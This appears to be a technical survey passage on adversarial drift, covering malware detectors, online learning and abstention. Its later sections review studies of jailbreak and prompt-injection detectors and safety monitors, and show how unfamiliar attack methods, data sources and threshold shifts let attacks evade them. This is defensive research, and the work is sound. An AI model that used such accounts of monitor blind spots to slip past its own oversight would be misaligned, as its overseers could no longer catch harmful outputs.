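In *Approaches to adversarial drift*, Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013) proposed two ways to keep detecting old attacks while learning new ones. Baqazi's summary slides, which have the same title, define adversarial drift as changes designed to evade the classifier now or to make later evasion easier. The first proposal is to train a separate classifier for each malware family and combine their results. In the example, a classifier for A and a classifier for B would together catch at least 95% of either method, because training on a new campaign with B would not change the classifier for A. However, combining classifiers can increase false alarms.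 If the store flags an app whenever any classifier does, ten classifiers that each flag 1% of benign apps could together flag up to 10%.

The second proposal is responsiveness, which means that once an analyst has labelled an important program, the system must classify it correctly from then on. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it allows some errors on the training data. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore supplement the classifier with lists of known bad and good programs. This stops an attacker from reusing a listed evasive program, but a slightly changed version may no longer match the list.

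None of these measures helps if attackers always have another method ready. Suppose, generously, that the detector catches 50% of attacks that use a new method and 90% of those that use any method it has trained on, however many there are. It averages 88% over two years if attackers introduce one new method in that time, and 82% if they introduce five. If they introduce one every month, it catches 50%, the same as a detector trained only on the latest month, because neither has trained on the current method.

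### Guarantees when any sequence of attacks is possible

The theory of online learning makes no assumption about where inputs come from. It compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the difference between their total losses is called regret. Suppose the store has N detectors and starts with equal confidence in each. Every month it picks one at random, in proportion to its confidence, and afterwards lowers its confidence in each detector according to how much malware that detector would have missed. If it lowers them at the right rate, then over T months

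$$\text{expected regret} \leq \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

This holds for every sequence of attacks, including one chosen by someone who knows the method and all past picks. With the three detectors in the example and 60 months, the average regret is at most 9.6 percentage points. The best fixed detector, trained on both methods, catches 90%, so the store is guaranteed to average at least 80%. With ten rounds a month over the same five years, the guarantee rises to 87%.

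The guarantee is relative to the best detector on the list. If the store has just the two single-method detectors and attackers alternate, each would have caught 72.5% on average, so the guaranteed rate is no higher than that. The guarantee also requires labels for every round and that attackers not learn the current pick before they act. An app store can hardly prevent them from learning it if they can submit test programs.

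A less obvious weakness of regret is that it treats the attacks as fixed. On an alternating sequence, the detector for A would have caught 72.5% of attacks. But if the store had kept using that detector, attackers would have stayed with B, and it would have caught 50%. So low regret does not mean that the store chose well when attackers react to its choices.

The bound also grows without limit as N does, which reflects a real limit on learning. Suppose every app has a score between 0 and 1 and is malicious if its score is above some unknown cutoff. The first app has a score of 0.5. Whichever label the store gives it, the cutoff may lie on the side that makes the label wrong. The next app's score is the midpoint of the range where the cutoff could still lie, and the same thing can happen again. For any fixed way of learning, some cutoff makes every answer wrong for as many rounds as one likes,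 even though that cutoff classifies every app correctly. If only 1,024 cutoffs were possible, a store that always followed the majority of the cutoffs consistent with the results so far would make at most ten mistakes. A finite list of cutoffs makes learning feasible here, just as a finite list of methods did earlier.

### Declining to classify

No classifier can be right about everything an attacker might send, so another option is to let it abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond Perturbations* that this allows a guarantee for arbitrary test inputs, without assuming an attack budget. Rejecting an input here means only that the classifier gives no verdict, and a store could send rejected inputs to a human analyst.

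They also need the new inputs as an unlabeled batch. Otherwise an attacker could find one malicious app that the detector misses and upload thousands of copies. Each copy would look unremarkable alone, but in a batch the copies would form a suspiciously dense cluster.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then searches for another classifier of the same kind that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again, stopping when it finds no more.

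In the unknown-cutoff example, suppose that all benign training apps score below 0.4 and all malicious ones above 0.6. Training puts the cutoff at 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.4 fits the data just as well, so the data don't determine whether an app scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 is benign or malicious. Rejectron rejects apps in that range if many new apps fall there, but not if almost none do.

This works because the true rule is one of the classifiers in the search. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted inputs, the search would have found the true rule and rejected the inputs h got wrong. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it seldom rejects new inputs from the same distribution.

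The guarantee depends on the number n of training inputs, with an equally large batch of new ones, and on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. With probability 1 − δ, wrong verdicts make up at most a share ε* of the batch, and so do rejections of inputs that nobody altered, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

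For 100,000 training apps and a 5% chance of failure, this gives:

| Classifier | VC dimension | ε* |
|---|---|---|
| A cutoff on one number | 1 | 1.9% |
| Linear, 10 features | 11 | 6.2% |
| Linear, 454 features, as in the thirteen-year Android study | 455 | 40% |

The last figure is useless in practice. Without shift, error falls roughly in proportion to d/n, but here it falls only with the square root of d/n, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this square-root rate in general. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates the algorithm with the same guarantee.

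The larger drawback is that the detector may reject many inputs, up to ε* plus the share that attackers altered. With ten features and attackers who alter 30% of apps, the store might have to send 36% to analysts. Attackers who cannot get malware through could still overload the analysts. Ordinary changes in apps can also increase rejections, because a legitimate app that uses a new interface is as unfamiliar to the detector as disguised malware. If new and old apps have nothing in common, the detector can reject everything and still meet the guarantee, which therefore becomes less useful as the gap between training and test data grows.

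The main theorem also assumes that the features fully determine the label, that this relation never changes, and that some classifier in the class matches it perfectly. The disguised fraud in the previous section violates the first assumption because it looks identical to a messaging app. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider the case where the best classifier errs on a small share η of inputs in both periods, but then no algorithm can guarantee that errors and unnecessary rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is about 8% when η is 5%.

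They tested a simplified version of the method on handwritten letters. It runs the old-versus-new test described earlier and rejects whatever is clearly new. For each of eight letters, an attacker found one image that the classifier got wrong and submitted 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. With a suitable threshold, the simplified method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without using the new batch, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% in the attack. Half of the letters in the attack were ordinary, so the 77% probably refers to the copies alone.

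### When attackers change slowly

These attackers all respond immediately and as well as they can, but real attackers may not. In a study cited by Goldwasser and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues examined explicit images that advertisers had altered to get past filters. They found seven main types of alteration, many of them crude, such as adding a large coloured rectangle, and concluded that the advertisers probably worked from a fixed set of tricks. This situation is much closer to that of the store that faces two methods than to that of the store that faces a new method every month. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia point out in *On temporal population drift in malware families* that malware detectors trained on labelled examples depend on similar stability, because they assume that malware changes very slowly or not at all.

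Each month's malware probably has much in common with earlier malware, since retraining would otherwise not work as well as it does. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared malware classifiers that never retrain with ones that retrain regularly or only after a drift detector raises an alarm. Across 400 experiments, retraining after an alarm was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining regularly. But these results are for ordinary accuracy, and in the experiments by McFadden and colleagues, monthly retraining did little to stop deliberate attacks.

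How slow is slow enough? Suppose attackers in the two-method example switch with probability q each month instead of always. Training on the latest month then catches

$$0.95(1-q) + 0.50q = 0.95 - 0.45q$$

This beats the 90% from training on both methods if q is below one in nine. So if attackers switch less often than about once in nine months, the store does better to assume this month will resemble last month. If attackers never return to an old method, training on the latest month is always better, because covering abandoned methods lowers accuracy with no benefit.

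Labeling delays make this harder, because antivirus verdicts can take about a year to settle. If attackers have a 5% chance of switching methods each month, a detector trained on last month's malware catches 93%. If its training data are twelve months old, attackers are using the same method as in those data only 64% of the time, and the detector catches 79%, compared with 90% if it is trained on both methods. A store that relies on short-term stability therefore needs attacks to stay the same for longer than it takes to label them.

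Designers can avoid the delay by predicting the next attack. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) explores this for malware. It cites earlier work in another field, where F1 fell over time by up to 17% for ordinary classifiers and by up to 7% for classifiers trained on simulated attacks. A designer who trains this way makes the store's move in the Stackelberg game, and the benefit depends on how closely the simulated attackers resemble the real ones.

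## Separating changes in attacks from changes in ordinary data

An app store cannot use a decline in robust accuracy alone to measure how quickly its attackers change methods. The train-test gap is a single number that does not separate the dates when the store trained its detector, when the ordinary data appeared, and when someone devised the attack method. Ordinary data means apps that nobody has altered to fool a detector, including malware as well as benign apps.

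While a detector is in use, apps and attacks change at the same time, because attackers in 2025 apply that year's techniques to that year's apps. A researcher can separate the two changes by applying a new technique to old malware, or an old technique to new malware.

### Changing one date at a time

Suppose a store tests a detector from 2020 and one from 2025 on apps from both years, using the best attack method known in each year. These invented figures show how much malware each detector still catches after the attack:

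| | 2020 attack | 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 detector, 2020 apps | 76% | 58% |
| 2020 detector, 2025 apps | 66% | 42% |
| 2025 detector, 2020 apps | 74% | 66% |
| 2025 detector, 2025 apps | 72% | 64% |

At a store that kept its old detector, detection fell from 76% to 42%, or 34 points. Changing only the attack lowers detection by 18 points, and changing only the apps lowers it by 10. The other 6 points arise because the new attack works better on new apps than on old ones, so assigning them to either cause would be arbitrary. Replacing the detector raises detection to 64%. With the new detector, the new attack still lowers detection by 8 points, but the new apps lower it by only 2.

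The table also hints that attackers adapted to the old detector. On 2025 apps, the new attack lowers detection by 24 points for the old detector and by 8 points for the new one. An attack that is stronger in general should reduce detection by similar amounts for both, while one developed against the old detector should reduce that detector's performance more. However, the same pattern would appear if the new detector had learned from malware altered by the new attack. The store can distinguish these explanations only by keeping such malware out of the training data.

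The result also depends on whether the store takes "the 2020 attack" to mean the altered apps that attackers made in 2020 or the method they used, run again on each detector. Rerunning a method that queries the detector will usually do more damage than reusing the old apps, because it can find new alterations for each detector.

Most published results on malware fill only one column of this table. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* aimed one fixed attack at old models, so it cannot show whether attackers adapted. McFadden and colleagues used the same attacks every year, so the attacks' success rates must have risen because the malware changed or the detectors aged, not because the attacks improved. But malware writers may still have adapted by rewriting the later samples to evade the detectors of their day, and nobody can collect malware as it was before its writer first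 tried to evade detection.

The data for the rows already exist. *McNdroid* includes changes in malware behaviour, in benign apps and in the mix of malware families, so a researcher could replace the benign apps and keep the old malware. A matching collection of dated attack methods is harder to find. Chatbots offer a better opportunity, because many attacks on them are reusable texts to which a user can attach any harmful request.

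### Ten months of jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its safety rules. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. They used only universal jailbreaks, which work with many different requests.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a website where users posted templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, they favoured templates with the most votes half the time, to imitate novices, and templates gaining votes fastest the other half, to imitate experienced users. About 900 more jailbreaks came from forums such as Reddit and Discord, after much relabelling by hand. Nearly all the templates lacked a harmful request, so the researchers added a randomly chosen one.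 The benign prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, which the researchers searched for hidden jailbreaks, finding 54.

They then trained a detector, a small language model, on the first month of labelled prompts. One copy stayed frozen. The other retrained every week, treating its own verdicts on that week's prompts as correct labels. These are the shares of jailbreaks that each copy missed:

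| | Whole period, 1% false alarms | Whole period, 0.1% false alarms | Last month, 1% false alarms | Last month, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Updated weekly | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The frozen detector had missed only 0.2% at the start. Weekly retraining with human labels did no better than retraining with the detector's own labels. The evidence that the frozen detector decayed is convincing, but the size of the decay is less certain. Its margin of error over ten repetitions was plus or minus two percentage points, and the figures for the last month come from a single run.

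Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if most of those labels are right. When the first detector had just one week of labelled data, the updated copy missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, while a frozen copy missed 2.0%. Updating every two months instead of every week raised the updated copy's miss rate to 3.7%.

For attacks unlike any in the training data, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that looks at what a prompt does:

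1. It checks whether the chatbot's answer was harmful, and stops if not.
2. A language model separates the template from the harmful request.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the template and sends each result to a small chatbot.
4. It reports a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm.

The ten requests each ask for a different kind of harm. If the chatbot ignores the new requests and keeps answering the original one, the answers all contain the same kind, and the monitor raises no alarm. At 1% false alarms it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. (The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the detection rate for the first group, but that is the share it missed.)

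They tested both systems on two automated attacks that were absent from the data, AutoDAN and GCG, which search by computer for text that makes a chatbot comply. Among the prompts that did produce a harmful answer, the systems detected these shares:

| | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that tests what the prompt does | 51% | 79% |
| Detector updated weekly | 10% | 14% |

This comes close to changing only the attack. It also shows that an attack's date may not show whether it is new to a detector. GCG appeared in 2023, the year the data cover, but Piet and colleagues had included only attacks written by people. Even with recent training, the weekly detector failed on GCG because it had no examples of that method.

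### What the ten months cannot separate

Piet and colleagues added the harmful requests at random, so a change in what people ask for cannot explain the rise in missed jailbreaks. But the templates and the benign prompts both changed. If the researchers kept the same threshold throughout, the change in templates must explain the whole rise. If they reset it to keep false alarms at 0.1% in the last month, the change in benign prompts may have contributed too, because raising a threshold lets more attacks through. The prompts are dated, so someone could check this by testing the frozen detector on December's jailbreaks and March's benign prompts.

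The data also cannot show how attackers respond to a detector. People voted for templates that worked on a chatbot, whose maker was updating its safety training, but the templates did not have to get past a detector of this kind. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. Attacks tailored to a detector generally evade it more often than a fixed set of test attacks does, so a deployed detector would probably miss a larger share of attacks than these miss rates suggest.

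The slow pace of change may partly reflect how the data was built. The 3,000 prompts from the website use only 74 templates, and votes accumulate, so a template that was popular in spring could still appear often in autumn. This makes it easier for a detector to learn from its own verdicts than if attackers dropped a template as soon as it stopped working.

Piet and colleagues describe the change as one in $P(x)$ and $P(y)$, and assume without testing that $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. This assumption is sensible for whole prompts but, as with apps, it may not hold for a detector's features.

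A more serious worry is that nearly all the jailbreaks come from two sources and the benign prompts from a third. A detector could do well by learning the style of each source, without learning much about jailbreaks. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but the problem is common in collections of this kind.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much such differences can inflate a score. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and benign prompts, and trained simple classifiers on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a prompt. He then compared ordinary cross-validation, in which prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing, with testing on one dataset after training on the other 17.

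Cross-validation with activations from Llama-3.1-8B gave an AUC of 0.996, meaning that a random malicious prompt scored higher than a random benign one 99.6% of the time. The AUC fell to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training, and the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models.

Some datasets contain only one class, so the results for them show separately what happens to attacks and to ordinary data:

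| | Errors when training included other prompts from the dataset | Errors when training excluded the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, all benign | 0.8% | 17.4% |
| Mosscap, all attempts to extract a password | 0.5% | 20.6% |

The two columns use somewhat different samples, but the differences between the columns are far too large for that to matter much. An unfamiliar source of harmless email caused almost as many errors as an unfamiliar source of attacks.

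The datasets differ in who made them and how, and Fomin did not arrange them by date, so none of this is decay over time. But if a benchmark's later months draw on new sources, a detector could appear to get worse over time, just as it can when the mix of app markets changes.

The classifiers may have learned to recognise datasets, which would explain the gap. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features lost much of their value when Fomin left out one of the datasets. But removing those 14 features changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. He also tried seven standard ways to make a classifier ignore the source, with effects ranging from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the directions in the activations that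 best identified each dataset reduced performance, which suggests that these directions also carry information about whether a prompt is harmful.

He says his test does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt. A classifier that did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar datasets could still fail against an attacker who studied it.

### New ordinary data, same attacks

Benign data can affect robustness even when the detector's scores for attacks stay the same, because operators usually choose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. Take the one-number detector again, with benign apps centred on −2, malicious apps on 2 and an attack budget of 1. A threshold of −0.36 flags 5% of benign apps and catches 91% of malware under attack. Now let benign apps move to −1, perhaps because developers adopt a new interface:

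| | Benign apps flagged | Malware caught under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5% | 91% |
| After it, with the old threshold | 26% | 91% |
| After it, with the threshold raised to restore 5% | 5% | 64% |

The malware and the attackers are the same in all three rows, but an operator who saw only the fall from 91% to 64% might well blame new attacks.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. The researchers set thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of one set of real prompts, depending on the language model. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts controlled false alarms better, but some detectors missed most attacks from certain families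 despite a high AUC.

They also changed the reference prompts that some detectors use to score new ones. In one experiment they replaced some malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling a single family of attacks, without changing the test prompts or the number of reference prompts. Improving detection of one family could reduce detection of others. So a detector can have several dates, since an operator may update the reference prompts or the threshold without retraining anything.

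Keeping a threshold fixed produces a different kind of error. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, which hides instructions for an AI system in text that it reads, such as an email or a web page. Biswas set the detectors' thresholds at 1% false alarms on one benchmark, then applied them to other collections. The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors gave the missed attacks scores very close to zero, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them. Both the attacks and the surrounding text changed between collections, so these figures combine the two effects.

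*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) offers a way to separate changes in attacks from changes in ordinary data. Liu tested fifteen detectors on the data that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and database records. One detector, PIGuard, had trained on 53 of the 62 attack texts in one collection, but only as short prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in a shop's database. At a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing attacks it had not. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, but having trained on an attack evidently helped it little when the surrounding data was unfamiliar.

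ProtectAI v2, a detector from 2024, also flagged many harmless tool outputs: 30.1% in one simulated environment and 66.9% in another, compared with 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. Its age may not be the cause. The fifteen detectors date from 2023 to 2026, but they also differ in design and training data, so comparing a new one with an old one does not isolate the effect of training date. One detector from 2026 missed about 80% of the attacks in the first environment.

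### New attacks, same requests

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, come closest to changing only the attack method. They applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to five language models. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict from the prompt alone whether the jailbreak would succeed.

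When every jailbreak method appeared in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left the ten most successful methods out of training, one at a time. Average accuracy on the missing method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. It exceeded 64% only for Ministral-8B, a model without safety training. The requests did not change, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot explain the drop. They conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal features.

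Part of the drop may come from a prior shift, here a change in how often attempts succeed. The probes were trained on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, but success rates vary widely between methods. A probe fitted to a 50% success rate will raise many false alarms on a method that rarely works, even if it separates successes from failures as well as before. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from a change in the features. A prior shift could also explain how some averages fell below the 50% that guessing would achieve.

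Changes to the chatbot can also make a monitor for successful jailbreaks less reliable. If the chatbot's maker fixes a flaw, a jailbreak that used to succeed may now fail, even though the prompt is the same. For a monitor that reads only the text, this is a concept shift in which only the labels change. For a probe, the update may also change the activations.

### Same attacks, new model

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) kept attack texts fixed and changed the version of the language model. It tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Other models had produced these altered texts in advance, so the attack could not adjust to the version under test.

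Newer versions were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, these were the results for three successive versions of GPT-3.5 when the attack altered the instructions but not the reviews:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0613 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 36% |
| 1106 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 80% |
| 0125 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 42% |

If we treat the last column as the attack success rate, we can split the fall from 55.6% to 3.8% as before. About 44 of the 52 points come from lost clean accuracy and only 8 from added vulnerability. Version 1106 often ignored the required answer format, which explains why it scored far below chance on a task with two possible answers.

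The same version resisted jailbreaks better than the other two. For that test, however, Liu and colleagues used attacks that revise a prompt after seeing the model's replies, so they kept the attack method fixed but the prompts varied. The two results concern different tasks and different kinds of attack, so they cannot be combined into one robustness score for the version.

They also tested the model behind the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" every week. One week in February 2024, clean accuracy fell on three of the five tasks and rose on one. OpenAI had switched the name from version 0613 to version 0125 that week, so customers who used the general name got a different model without changing their settings.

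Customers of hosted monitors face the same problem. Between two runs of *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, the commercial monitor Lakera Guard's false alarm rate on prompts rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the vendor updated the monitor. Scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano also fell by 4.3 and 3.0 points, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Choosing a specific version did not guarantee that the service would stay the same.

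An operator who rents a monitor needs a fixed set of prompts, some ordinary and some already altered by attackers, to run through it every week. The ordinary data and the attacks in that set stay the same, so if the results change by more than chance would explain, the service itself has changed.

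## Choosing a repair and checking its effect on robustness

An operator whose monitor has become less robust can move its threshold, retrain it, label new data or send more of its verdicts to human review. Knowing the type of shift helps the operator choose among these repairs. A repair that restores clean accuracy can leave robustness unchanged or even reduce it. The operator should therefore run the same attack before and after each repair and compare both attack success and accuracy.

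### A new threshold for prior shift

If only malware's share has changed, the store does not need to retrain. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, restate the standard correction, which multiplies the detector's old probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new share to its old one, and then rescales:

$$P_{new}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{old}(y \mid x)\,P_{new}(y)/P_{old}(y)}{\sum_{y'} P_{old}(y' \mid x)\,P_{new}(y')/P_{old}(y')}$$

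Suppose malware falls from 50% to 20% of apps. The ratios of new to old share are 0.4 for malware and 1.6 for benign apps, so an app with an old score of 0.8 now has an even chance of being malicious. The store should therefore flag apps that score above 0.8 instead of 0.5.

In the one-number Gaussian model, this moves the threshold from 0 to ¼ ln(0.8/0.2), or 0.35. With an attack budget of 1, the results at the new malware share are:

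| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Malware caught under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, unchanged | 97.7% | 95.0% | 84% | 14% |
| 0.35, the standard correction | 98.3% | 94.1% | 74% | 22% |
| −0.04, corrected for attacked data | 97.6% | 95.0% | 85% | 13% |

The standard correction raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. False alarms matter more when most apps are benign, so the best threshold for unaltered apps misses more malware. It also lets an attacker disguise more of the malware that would otherwise be caught. If malware's share had risen to 80% instead, the threshold would have moved to −0.35 and attack success would have dropped to 8%.

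The last row applies the same correction to malware that attackers have already moved down by 1. When half of all apps were malicious, the best threshold under attack was −0.5. It is now −0.04, so a store that expects attacks can keep an existing threshold of 0.

Heiser and colleagues also offer adjustments for a store that knows the new share but not the type of shift. The adjustments change all the predictions until their average matches the known share. They prove that the right adjustment lowers the average loss of the probability estimates if the share is exact, and in their experiments an approximate share often worked too. The proof covers the inputs the store receives but not changes an attacker could then make to them.

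The correction can do harm if the store estimates malware's new share from its own flags. Suppose half of all apps are malicious and attackers with a budget of 2 start hiding half of the malicious ones. The formula from the section on diagnosis then puts malware's share at 25%. The store raises its threshold to 0.27, and detection under attack falls from 50% to 39%.

### Reweighting old data for covariate shift

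The usual repair for covariate shift is to retrain on the old labelled apps, using importance weights to give more influence to the kinds of app that have become more common.

Weighting the loss helps when the detector is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose it applies a single threshold to all apps, but the best threshold is 0 for games and 1 for messaging apps. The trained threshold will fall between the two, and it should move towards 1 if messaging apps become more common. The weights help little if the detector can use a different threshold for each kind of app, and not at all if the boundary is already in the best place, as in the earlier example where the clusters moved from ±2 to ±1. To repair robustness, the weighted loss must also include the attack.

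Importance weighting cannot correct for inputs outside the training support. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted loss equals the true loss if the training data cover everything that occurs in use, and is always too low otherwise. Suppose 30% of new apps use a new interface, and the detector gets 60% of these wrong but only 10% of the others. The true error is 25%. The old data contain no apps with the new interface, so the weighted error is 0.7 × 10%, or 7%, and it would stay at 7% even if the detector got every app with the new interface wrong.

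Fang and colleagues' solution requires some labelled new data. It separates familiar from unfamiliar examples, uses the familiar ones to calculate weights for the old data, and adds the unfamiliar ones directly to the training set. In one demonstration, the training data covered two of four squares on a grid and the test data covered all four. With one new labelled point in each square, their method found a good boundary where ordinary weighting failed completely.

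Even where the old data cover the new inputs, real data often violate the earlier condition on the average squared weight, according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017).

### When the weights stop working

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports a less visible failure in four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. Leong used importance weights to repair conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. The method uses labelled calibration examples to make the sets large enough to contain the right label for a target percentage of inputs (the coverage), such as 90%. If a set contains both labels or neither, the classifier abstains.

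Coverage can fall when the inputs change, so Leong used a domain classifier to reweight the calibration examples. For three of the four safety classifiers, the domain classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every calibration example then got the same weight, the lowest allowed, so the reweighting had almost no effect, and no error message appeared to show this.

The effective sample size reveals this problem:

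$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is close to 1 if a single example dominates, and equals the number of examples if all the weights are the same. People usually worry about low values, but the value here, about 300 out of 300, is just as bad because equal weights cannot correct for a shift.

The domain classifier had too many features for the 300 calibration examples available, because the safety classifiers represent each prompt by between 768 and 4,096 numbers. In a control for one safety classifier, Leong split ordinary prompts at random into two groups. A domain classifier told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training prompts but did little better than guessing on others. An engineer should therefore always test a domain classifier on held-out data before using its weights.

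Compressing each prompt to 32 numbers largely solved the problem for two safety classifiers when public jailbreak prompts replaced ordinary ones:

| | Coverage with the original weights | Coverage after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.5% | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 89.5% |

With 128 numbers, the weights became useless again for both. Leong did not measure whether compression restores coverage under other shifts.

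These results are stronger evidence of how the method fails than of how well the repair works. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the class proportions had changed as well as the inputs. Leong also did not measure how often the classifiers abstained. A prediction set that contains both labels always includes the correct one, so a classifier can reach full coverage by abstaining on every input.

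### New labels for concept shift

Reweighting cannot repair concept shift, as the earlier example of disguised fraud showed. Heiser and colleagues call it hard to adapt to because the relation between features and labels has changed in an unknown way. If the app store changed its definition of malware, for example to include adware, it can relabel its old apps and retrain on those. If the malware has changed, the store needs labels for new apps.

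Labels are expensive, so researchers have developed many ways to choose which inputs to label. The most common is to pick those on which the detector has the lowest confidence. *CITADEL* combines low confidence with a small gap between the scores of the two classes and a large distance from known data. Inputs near the decision boundary are also the easiest for attackers to push across it, so labeling them should help with robustness too.

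Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared eight ways to choose inputs on Android and Windows malware. They also combined them with pseudo-labels, which are the detector's own confident verdicts:

1. Analysts label a few informative samples from the new batch.
2. The detector retrains on these and the old data.
3. The retrained detector labels the remaining samples it is confident about.
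4. It retrains again on everything.

Human labels come first so that the detector has partly adapted before it generates pseudo-labels. The best combinations detected malware about as well as full labelling with up to 90% fewer human labels, but Minnei and colleagues measured only clean performance.

Attackers can exploit both parts of this method. If malware scores near zero, the detector is confident that it is benign, so analysts never see it. The detector then pseudo-labels it "benign" and trains on it, and so learns to treat the disguise as a sign of harmless software. The jailbreak detector that updated itself weekly did well using its own labels, but few of the attacks it faced were getting past it. Alam and colleagues, who developed a pseudo-labelling method for malware, accept that it can delay the effects of drift but may eventually need real labels.

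The store can reduce this risk by spending part of its labelling budget on a random sample of the apps the detector cleared. If 5% of cleared apps are disguised malware, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. At 1%, the chance falls to 63%, so detecting rare attacks requires larger samples or another way to identify suspicious apps.

### Training against attacks

When attack success has risen on malware the detector still catches, better labels alone may not be enough. In the Android detector experiments described earlier, monthly retraining on ordinary apps improved accuracy but barely reduced attack success. The usual next step is adversarial training, whose main drawback is that it protects only against attacks similar to those used in training.

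*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, the April 2026 study, shows this with two attacks on a Windows malware detector that turns each program into an image. One attack uses full access to the model to change every pixel slightly. The other rewrites the program around its function calls and inserts instructions that do nothing, so the program still works.

The researchers trained separate defences against each attack. The best defence against small pixel changes cut that attack's success from 100% to 3.2%. A defence trained on rewritten programs cut the other attack's success from 13% to 5.1%. Neither defence protected against the other attack, as this table shows, with the pixel attack at four times the small budget:

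| Added to training | Malware caught, no attack | Success of larger pixel attack | Success of rewritten programs | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% | 0.24 |
| Small pixel changes | 66.6% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 0.90 |
| Larger pixel changes | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten new malware | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% | 0.76 |
| Rewritten new and old malware | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% | 18.40 |

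The defence against small pixel changes mostly failed when the changes were four times as large. Training on larger changes gave better protection, but the detector then missed more ordinary malware. In the column for rewritten programs, the small differences between the first three rows mean little because the rates varied a lot from month to month.

For an app store, the defence in the fourth row looks like the best choice. It adds half an hour to each update and barely reduces detection. The pixel attack alters the detector's input directly, whereas a real attacker has to deliver a program, so its 100% success rate is less alarming than it looks beside the 13%. All the attack rates come from malware that every version of the detector caught, which was as few as 54 samples in one month's test.

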